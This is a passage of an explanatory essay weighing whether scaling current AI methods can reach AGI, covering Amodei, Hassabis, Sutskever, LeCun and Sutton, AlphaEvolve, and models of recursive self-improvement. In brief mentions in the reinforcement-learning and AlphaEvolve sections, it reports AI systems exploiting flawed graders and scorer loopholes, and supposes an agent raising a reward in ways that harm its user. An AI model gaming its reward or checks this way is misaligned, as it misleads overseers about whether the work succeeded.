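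In a separate test that let it write and run code, Astra built small programs that simulated the game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs are a world model in Hassabis's sense, because Astra used them to predict and plan. Astra is a general-purpose language model that wrote its theory of the game as code, without a special architecture for modelling environments.

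But these worlds are unusually easy to model because, as in Go, the rules are exact. Once Astra has them right, a plan of a hundred steps is as reliable as a plan of one. In the physical world, an error that grows by 5% with each step would be about 130 times as large after a hundred steps. ARC Prize itself notes that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a physical environment as the user moves through it, so it has to produce the consequences of actions as well as plausible video. One way to test the physics of such models is to film a real event, such as a ball rolling into a row of blocks, give a model the opening seconds, and compare its continuation with the rest of the footage. This could reveal that the blocks land in the wrong places even when the generated video looks convincing.

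Astra's success is therefore weak evidence of whether the physical gap Hassabis describes is closing. But it shows that one kind of world model can emerge from methods labs already use, which weakens the assumption that the other kind needs a breakthrough.

### Solving problems and choosing them

AI made real progress in mathematical research in 2026, mostly on questions that mathematicians had already asked. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, if removing any one line never splits the network, one can choose a set of closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. The outlines of a cube's six faces form such a set, since every edge borders two faces. The hard part is proving the conjecture for networks that have no such obvious faces.

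OpenAI cites the result as an example of the model's ability but doesn't say who has checked the proof. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line or translate it into a formal language that a computer can verify. Until they do, a company's announcement is weaker evidence than a published proof. Romero likewise lists refuting a conjecture by Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open problems, as something the newest models can do.

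A sound proof of such a conjecture is new knowledge rather than repeated human text, so the strongest version of the claim that models can't create anything new is hard to defend. But Hassabis would ask where the conjecture came from. Someone had to notice the pattern in the 1970s and see that it was worth decades of effort.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to conjectures than to proofs, because showing that a conjecture is true doesn't show that it is interesting. A computer can produce any number of true statements, such as equations that add two large numbers, and nearly all are worthless. A model trained to propose conjectures that are true and hard to prove might still produce ones that interest no one.

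METR has begun to test something close to this ability in its own field. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements that include open-ended work as well as longer tasks. In one task, models had to design a new evaluation of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring, a modest version of deciding what is worth proving. METR's researchers judged the designs.

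METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers.

Even so, the designs improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. If judgement needed an undiscovered idea, we might have expected no improvement. Training on tasks that software can check may improve judgement indirectly, or developers may have found ways to reward it with human graders. We can't determine which from Anthropic's published scores. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish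 because each result depends on expert opinions, which take time to form.

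## Who thinks scale is enough, and who thinks the approach is wrong?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks known methods and more compute will probably be enough to reach AI at the level of Nobel laureates. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks researchers first have to discover a better way for machines to learn. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models are the wrong foundation, while David Silver and Richard Sutton think AI relies too heavily on human data. All of them expect to need a lot of compute, so they disagree mainly about how to use it.

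### Why Amodei expects known methods to be enough

Amodei set out his view in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still holds it (Patel, in *Dario Amodei*). He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with seven basic things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable. Predicting the next token is one such objective and earning rewards is another, so he regards reinforcement learning as part of the hypothesis.

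Amodei's main evidence is what he saw at OpenAI. The company trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and the model did poorly on other kinds of writing. It trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks, and he thinks that with enough variety the skills will generalise.

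Amodei gives two reasons why present methods may cover the gap in continual learning. Training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, so it has less to learn on the job. A model can also learn from its context window, where a million tokens is equivalent to days or weeks of reading for a person. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code before it starts. Amodei thinks these "may just be enough", though he allows that gaps could remain. He also sees a good chance that someone will solve continual learning within a year or two.

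Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code contains most of what a newcomer needs to know. He employs video editors who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Language models do a passable job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them as he would a person. Amodei answered that a model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask questions. But some of an editor's judgement may be hard to put into words.

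Amodei also suggests making context windows longer, which he calls an engineering problem. Patel thought six months of experience might take 10 million to 100 million tokens. In a standard transformer, filling a window of 100 million tokens takes ten thousand times as many comparisons as filling one of a million. Patel also pointed out that windows had hardly grown in the previous two years, and that users find models get worse when the windows are very full. Amodei said this decline can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones.

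Another objection is that laboratories wouldn't need to build special training tasks for Slack or a web browser if their models could pick up new skills quickly. Amodei replied that the aim is general ability and the individual skills are incidental, as they were in pretraining. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that reinforcement learning clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't yet. Learning on the fly would also be less useful if developers replaced the model every two months and lost what it had learned.

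### The conversation at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis discussed their disagreement on stage at Davos in January 2026. Amodei was forecasting a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, which is similar to the bar Hassabis sets, so they disagree about more than definitions.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei expected models to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and then to help build their successors, which would speed up everything else. Hassabis agreed that this was plausible in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result quickly. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment to test a prediction. He also repeated his view that inventing new questions and theories might need something more, perhaps "one or two missing ingredients".

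Amodei partly agrees. A month later, he told Patel he was 90% confident of reaching his goal within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. But he thought skills learned on verifiable tasks were already carrying over to such work.

Hassabis also said that if AI systems that improve themselves don't "deliver the goods" on their own, then world models and continual learning, which are on his list of gaps, will have to work. This leaves open the possibility that known methods could reach AGI indirectly, through self-improving systems. The two men differ about how likely that is and how soon it could happen, but neither rules out the other's route.

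### Why Sutskever thinks research matters again

Sutskever's view is especially significant because he helped make the case for scale. He was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what neural networks could do with graphics chips, and he later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Patel's earlier interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, dates from his time at OpenAI and has a section headed "New ideas are overrated".

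By November 2025, Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and his emphasis had changed. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". Scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because they knew more data and compute would improve the model. But pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a hundred times the present scale would transform everything, though he was sure it would make a difference.

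His central argument is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain how a model can get excellent scores and still reintroduce an old bug when fixing a new one.

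Models also need far more data than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million words by the age of 15, and Chinchilla's training text was several thousand times as long. Amodei thinks this comparison is unfair because evolution gave people a brain with a good deal of structure, while a language model starts from random numbers. Pretraining therefore has to supply some of what people get from evolution, as well as what a child learns.

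Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. LeCun has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalled that his own eyesight was probably good enough for driving when he was five. Evolution can't have directly prepared us for mathematics or programming, however, because our ancestors did neither, and people still learn them reliably from few examples. He infers that people have a better general method of learning.

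This is a good answer to Amodei, but it doesn't settle the matter. Evolution could have given people general abilities, such as following a chain of cause and effect, that happen to be useful in programming. A model might acquire the same abilities through pretraining. That would be enormously expensive, but it would only have to happen once, since every copy of the model would have them. Inefficient learning is a much greater handicap if the model has to repeat it for each new job. Amodei expects the context window to prevent that, but Sutskever doesn't think present methods lead to a system that learns as people do.

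Sutskever discussed one possible improvement, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. Training could then discourage a bad idea as soon as it looked unpromising, without waiting for the final grade. But he thought a value function would only make learning faster, and that reliable generalisation needed something more fundamental. He has ideas about what that is but declined to describe them, so nobody outside SSI can assess them.

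### A critic of scaling who needs more compute

Sutskever argued in 2025 that showing a new idea works doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that researchers widely adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from an idea that fails at larger scales.

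SSI seems to have reached that stage. In July 2026 it made a deal with Nvidia that will increase SSI's compute about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's secret work. The investment is only modest evidence that the work is promising, because Nvidia also gains when SSI uses its chips, and SSI had published no research papers or notable models.

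The following month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported claims that SSI had built a model whose parameters change while it reads a document. If true, this would be a large step towards continual learning. But the report relied on unnamed experts, an investor's remark about a coming launch, and a researcher's post about a model from an unnamed company. Sutskever did not comment.

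Sutskever's idea of finding a better method and then scaling it is close to what Hassabis recommended in May 2025. The main difference is that Hassabis wants to add the new method to large language models, while Sutskever seems willing to rethink how developers train them.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" says

Amodei told Patel that his hypothesis is basically the same as the one in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Sutton. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and one of the sharpest critics of language models. Sutton and Amodei can both appeal to the essay because it favours a kind of method without saying which method is best.

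Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers tried to build in what people know, such as chess strategy or the way the mouth forms sounds. This helped at first, then progress levelled off. The large advances eventually came from general methods, such as search and learning, that kept improving as computing became cheaper. Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they planned as if their compute would stay the same, even though it always grew enormously over a slightly longer period.

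The essay therefore argues against putting human knowledge into the machine by hand. It gives no reason to think that enlarging any particular model will be enough, and it is compatible with breakthroughs that make good use of more compute, such as the transformer.

Language models fit the lesson in that nobody programs grammar into them and they improve with compute, which is the point Amodei stresses. Sutton stresses that they also conflict with it, because in pretraining they learn from text that people wrote. The method therefore depends on a supply of human knowledge that doesn't grow as chips get cheaper.

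The lesson also suggests how to close the gaps on Hassabis's list. A programmer could write rules for what an assistant should remember, but Sutton would expect a system that learns what is worth keeping, as Google's Titans is designed to do, to eventually outperform them. Hassabis largely agrees. When Kantrowitz asked whether a system with a lot of hard-coded parts could count as AGI, he said no, though it depended on what "a lot" means. He is interested in hybrids such as AlphaGo, which paired a neural network with search. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, so such a hybrid is consistent with the essay.

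### Learning from experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Sutton set out their alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that a system trained to imitate people will struggle to go beyond what people know. A model trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. To do better than its sources, the model would have to make predictions, test them against the world and revise its explanations.

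They propose that AI should learn mostly from the results of its actions. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of many short conversations. It would act on its surroundings through software, sensors or machines, and plan its actions by predicting their effects, without having to reason in human language. Its rewards would come from measured results. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months, whereas today a person might rate its advice as good or bad.

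Their best evidence in mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. They can also point to AlphaZero, which learned board games with no human examples at all. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that this line of work was probably the best so far on continual learning, but that it remains to be seen whether the techniques will carry over to the real world.

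The hard part is finding a reward. A proof checker gives a quick and reliable answer, but a sleep score can improve for reasons unrelated to the agent's advice. An agent could also raise the score in ways that harm the user. DeepSeek found that a model will exploit a flawed grader even in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust what counts as success as they go, which brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to rely on less.

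It is also unclear how far experience can replace human data. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1-Zero both began with pretrained language models, so they relied on human text for their first successes. Starting with no human data would be extremely slow in fields such as medicine, where random actions would almost never earn a reward. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 therefore supports part of the argument, but Amodei can also cite it in support of his view. To tell the two views apart, someone would have to build an agent that keeps improving from years of real use without a growing supply of human examples.

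### LeCun's case for a different foundation

LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the world. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child can't yet read but understands that unsupported objects fall. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so the comparison probably overstates how much a child learns from seeing.

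He also argues that a system shouldn't try to predict every detail. In a video of a car passing a tree, the car's path is predictable but the movement of each leaf isn't, and a model that has to generate every pixel will waste computation on the leaves. In LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each part of the video into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the numbers for the part it has seen to predict those for the part it hasn't. Training reduces the difference between the predicted numbers and the encoder's numbers for the unseen part, so the model can leave out unpredictable details. Developers also have to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same numbers, because the predictions would then be perfect but the numbers wouldn't distinguish one scene from another. To plan, the system predicts the results of several possible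 actions and chooses the one whose result is closest to its goal.

Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. Its researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of footage of robot arms, and used it to control arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. The robots could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere without further training. This shows that the approach can work for simple physical tasks, but not yet that it can work for mathematics, programming or general conversation, where language models are far ahead.

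Hassabis shares LeCun's belief in world models but rejects his conclusion about language models. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models (broadly trained models such as Gemini) would be a key component of AGI. He thinks the only debate is whether they are "a key component or the only component". Google already trains Gemini on images and video as well as text, and plans to merge its video generator into the same model, so Hassabis has less need to choose between the two approaches. But if LeCun is right about pixels, a video generator is an inefficient way to learn physics.

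One of LeCun's older arguments has held up badly. He said that language models drift into error because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a small chance, e, of introducing an error the model can't recover from, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers got longer. The formula is correct only if models never recover from their mistakes, and reasoning models often do.

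### Where most researchers stand

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 with its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of respondents worked in universities.

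The survey is useful evidence that confidence in scaling is a minority view among researchers outside the leading companies. But the respondents were not a random sample, and academics seldom have the compute to work on the largest models. The wording also leaves it unclear what counts as a current approach. Someone who thought in 2024 that pretraining alone would fall short might have answered "unlikely" and later decided that reasoning models supplied what was missing. The survey also predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

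Hassabis is more optimistic about scaling than most of these respondents, since he gives it even odds and they called it "unlikely". But in March 2026, Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Hassabis was "no longer on board" with pure scaling, and grouped him with Sutskever and LeCun. That is fair if pure scaling means only enlarging existing models, but Hassabis has much more faith in those models than LeCun does.

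The article is mainly about a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The two statements are compatible, because a person can know one way to build something and still expect to find a much better one. Altman's bet is about the fastest route to AGI, and it doesn't imply that he thinks the transformer can't reach it.

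Brin is harder to place because he ranks new methods above compute, as Sutskever does, but expected AGI before 2030 and intended Gemini to be the first AGI. He therefore seems to think that ordinary work will keep producing new methods, which would make him nearly as optimistic about the present path as Amodei.

### Which of these views could turn out to be wrong

Amodei has taken the clearest risk of being proved wrong, because his forecast for software engineering runs out in January 2027. According to OpenAI's figures for October 2026, its agents completed only about a third of its researchers' four- to eight-hour tasks without help. This suggests that Amodei's forecast was too optimistic, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's models and about more routine programming. In February 2026 he also gave even odds that his larger goal would be reached in one to three years. Anthropic still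 appears to expect rapid change. According to Zvi's *AI #193*, it warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

The hypothesis behind these forecasts is harder to refute. With seven ingredients to adjust, Amodei can attribute almost any failure to narrow data or a poor objective, and any successful new training method can count as a better objective. But he has said that if the hypothesis failed, models would master everything a computer can check and only partly master the rest. METR's results from late 2026 somewhat resemble this, because progress was much clearer on checkable tasks than on those that need judgement. Models were also improving at the judgement tasks, though, so they may just take longer to master them.

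Sutskever predicted that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out". The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign of that yet, but he expected models to keep improving and companies to keep earning large revenues even as the approach stalled. His doubt about a hundredfold increase in scale is easier to test, because training compute would reach that increase by late 2028 if it grew fivefold a year. He also expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive between 2030 and 2045, a range too wide to test soon.

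The results from ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest reading of his argument, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But they don't refute the argument, because the model retained what it learned only until the game ended. The gap between benchmark scores and success on OpenAI's internal work is what he would expect of the student who practised for 10,000 hours.

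LeCun's position is somewhat weaker in domains with exact rules, because Astra could write its own world model of a game as a program. His claim about the physical world is largely unaffected. If a future AGI combined a language model with video, robot data and reinforcement learning, LeCun could say it was no longer a language model, while Hassabis could say the language model was its key component. To settle who was right, they would need to agree beforehand on how much of the system has to come from each part.

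## Can AI systems find the missing ideas themselves?

Amodei expects models to speed up AI research by helping to build their successors, and Hassabis has not ruled out that self-improving systems could reach AGI on their own. If either happens, a laboratory could use compute to look for breakthroughs as well as to train larger models.

### How compute could turn into better methods

A lab can use extra compute to run more copies of an AI researcher and more experiments. If these lead to a better method, the same chips can run more copies or train a stronger model, which may find the next improvement. For example, if 1,000 copies find a way to halve the compute each one needs, the lab can run 2,000 on the same chips.

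Even if AI does all the research, whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first halving took a year. If each halving takes three times as much work as the last, 2,000 copies will need 18 months for the second and 4,000 copies will need 27 months for the third, so progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven, so progress speeds up.

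In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They wanted a stricter test than whether AI contributes to its own improvement, because almost any technology does that. Even full automation of AI research might not meet their test.

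More copies may also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this with what economists call a stepping-on-toes parameter. If that parameter were 0.5, four times as much research effort would only double the rate of progress.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The clearest public example of an AI system improving its own training is AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025. A user gives it a description of a problem, a simple first program, and a scorer, which is a separate program that runs each candidate solution and gives it a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

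1. It selects some of the programs that have scored well so far.
2. It asks Gemini models to suggest changes to them. The faster model, Flash, provides a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, provides better ones.
3. The scorer runs each new program and grades it.
4. The better programs become the starting points for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. The scorer could count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape. AlphaEvolve could edit the network directly, but evolving programs that search for a good network usually works better, with perhaps 100 seconds for each search. A single suggestion from the language model takes a lot of time and computation,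 but it can then lead to millions of attempts that each take very little.

Google has used the system on its own hardware and software. The table gives results from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and its follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Problem | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
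| FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, down from 49 |
| Deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory | Two days' work, where people had needed months |

The matrix algorithm is the easiest of these to check independently. The savings inside Google are the company's own figures.

At Google's scale, a 1% cut in training time saves a lot of money, but it is a small step in algorithmic progress. If the methods behind language models improve threefold a year, it would take about 110 such cuts to match one year's progress. The figures also imply that the routine took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so AlphaEvolve could have saved at most that much by speeding it up.

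Cunningham and colleagues expect this to happen often. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others, so progress may come in spurts, each ending when the less improved parts become the bottleneck. Some routines are also close to their limit. One that runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast.

AlphaEvolve can improve a system more where engineers have optimised it less. Google DeepMind reports in its follow-up that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Engineers had probably optimised that model far less than Gemini.

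### Why it needs a scorer

AlphaEvolve can only improve what its scorer measures, and it works best when small improvements raise the score a little. Georgiev and colleagues tried using it to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. They could have counted the pairs that touch, but then a near miss would have scored no better than two cylinders far apart. Scoring the distances between the cylinders led to faster progress.

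AlphaEvolve also finds loopholes in how its solutions are scored. When a scorer checked a condition only at certain points, for instance, the system sometimes found solutions that met the condition at those points but broke it in between. DeepSeek had the same problem with flawed graders in reinforcement learning.

Much of the skill therefore lies in deciding what to measure. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem in only a few hours, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the subject used it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

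AI systems can also do much better when they are told what is possible. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found only fairly weak solutions until the researchers told it how good a solution could be. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the best known result, without being told how. Nobody can give an AI system that kind of hint at the frontier of AI research.

Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on one chip. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates, and at that rate every thousand would take about 5,000 hours of chip time.

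To score a new design for a language model, the system would have to train a model with it. Testing 1,000 designs, each at a thousandth of the size of Grok 4's training run, would take as much compute as training Grok 4. At 10¹⁹ FLOP each, the 1,000 tests would take only a fifty-thousandth as much, but some ideas, including the transformer, show much less of their advantage at that size. A search that relied on such small tests could therefore discard designs that would be much better at full scale.

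Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time and effort to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs may need such insights. But reasoning models were largely a new combination of old ideas, so a system that only combines known ideas could still find something important.

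### Brin's definition and Hassabis's caution

In June 2026, Brin answered questions at AGI House during a Google DeepMind event for developers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI*, he said he thinks of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself". He acknowledged that others take it to mean doing anything a person can do, and said "probably those people are more correct".

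Brin called these "two different things". He considers world models essential for a system that can do everything people do, because it has to understand the physical world and act in it. He had spent little time with Google's newest video model because he was "deep into self-improvement game".

He also guessed that something close to a transformer could be AGI, though he stressed how much transformers have changed since 2017. This fits his apparent view in 2025 that steady refinement may be enough.

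Code is important to this plan because researchers test most of their ideas by writing and running programs. According to the summary of the talk in *Sergey Brin* (2026), Brin admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding. In the excerpt transcribed on the same page, he said that training a model on code can also improve its mathematical reasoning. He gave asking for "a better neural net training algorithm" as an example of the broader requests people can now make of a model, and said that even Google doesn't know exactly where Gemini's limits are.

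Brin's definition is much narrower than Hassabis's. A system that did excellent AI research and nothing else could meet it without having any of Mozart's abilities. The definition also needs a threshold for how much self-improvement counts, because AlphaEvolve has already improved Gemini's training by 1% and nobody calls it AGI. One possible threshold is Cunningham and colleagues' idea of self-sustaining acceleration. If Brin already had self-improvement in mind in May 2025, he and Hassabis were forecasting different events.

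Hassabis was more cautious in that conversation. AlphaEvolve was a week old, and Kantrowitz asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. "No, not an uncontrolled one," he said, according to The Singju Post. He called AlphaEvolve "an interesting first experiment" and agreed that a self-improvement loop could make progress even faster.

His own laboratory had built such a loop in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess or Go in less than 24 hours. But he said this worked in "quite limited game domains" and that it remained to be seen whether it could work more generally. The rules of a game determine who won, so the program can be scored accurately without a separate judge, and because it plays against itself, its opponent improves whenever it does. A laboratory searching for a good method of continual learning has neither advantage.

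### How much AI is speeding up research

Beyond AlphaEvolve, researchers at the laboratories now use general-purpose agents for much of their daily work. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public evidence on how much this helps. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

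These figures are hard to interpret. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Lines of code are an even weaker measure of progress. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, they work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Some of the extra code may also be for experiments that nobody would have thought worth running before.

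OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. Still, the increase suggests that OpenAI considers the agents valuable, because it could have used those chips for experiments or training.

There is also some evidence about judgement, which matters more for finding new ideas. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but do badly on complex debugging.

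This is a serious weakness because research also involves finding out why something unexpected happened. It fits the low success rates of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' longer tasks. AI is clearly contributing to AI research, but most of the evidence is about running experiments and tuning existing methods. None of it shows an AI system discovering something on the scale of the transformer.

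### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combined estimates like these into a rough test. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, u is how much research effort rises with each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how many points the model gains when algorithms become more efficient.

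They set r at 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both grown about threefold a year. They estimated c at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index. With these values, the feedback is strong enough only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI was helping programmers at all. If productivity has grown fourfold since then, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

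Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% a point, each improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another a little over half as large, which leads to a third in the same proportion, and so on. Together, they would more than double the original gain. But the process depends on outside inputs and slows down if they stop growing.

The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, each point has been worth about 4%, which is below both thresholds. A doubling may be closer to the truth than the fourfold estimate, because the fourfold estimate covers people's work but leaves out the compute their experiments need.

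An average over 16 points could also hide a recent acceleration. If productivity doubled over the last four points, it rose about 19% per point, which is above even the stricter threshold. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish more of the data behind such estimates, including how they divide their research budgets and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

Forecasts made before the latest models came out were fairly cautious. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was much more confident in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

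### What happens if experiments need compute

Even excellent AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

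F is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. γ is the weight given to compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is zero, the scarcer input limits research. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

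The table shows what would happen if a laboratory had 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute, with both inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |

At σ = 0.5, no number of researchers could more than double the original amount. Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour's weight is also a third, the increase at σ = 1 falls from 32-fold to tenfold.

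Whitfill and Wu then ask whether progress would become explosive if AI could replace human researchers but the amount of compute stayed fixed. This could happen when σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. When σ is below 1, it could happen only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that progress would become explosive even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

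There are good arguments on both sides. A researcher with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and learn more from each. But someone eventually has to test whether an idea works at scale, and that test gets more expensive as the largest models grow.

A lot depends on how well researchers can predict the result of a large training run from a small one. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. If AI systems could make reliable predictions from even smaller tests, they would ease the bottleneck without new chips. Scaling laws already allow such predictions for known designs, but prediction is harder for a new design because nobody has measured how its performance changes with scale.

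### Two estimates from the same data

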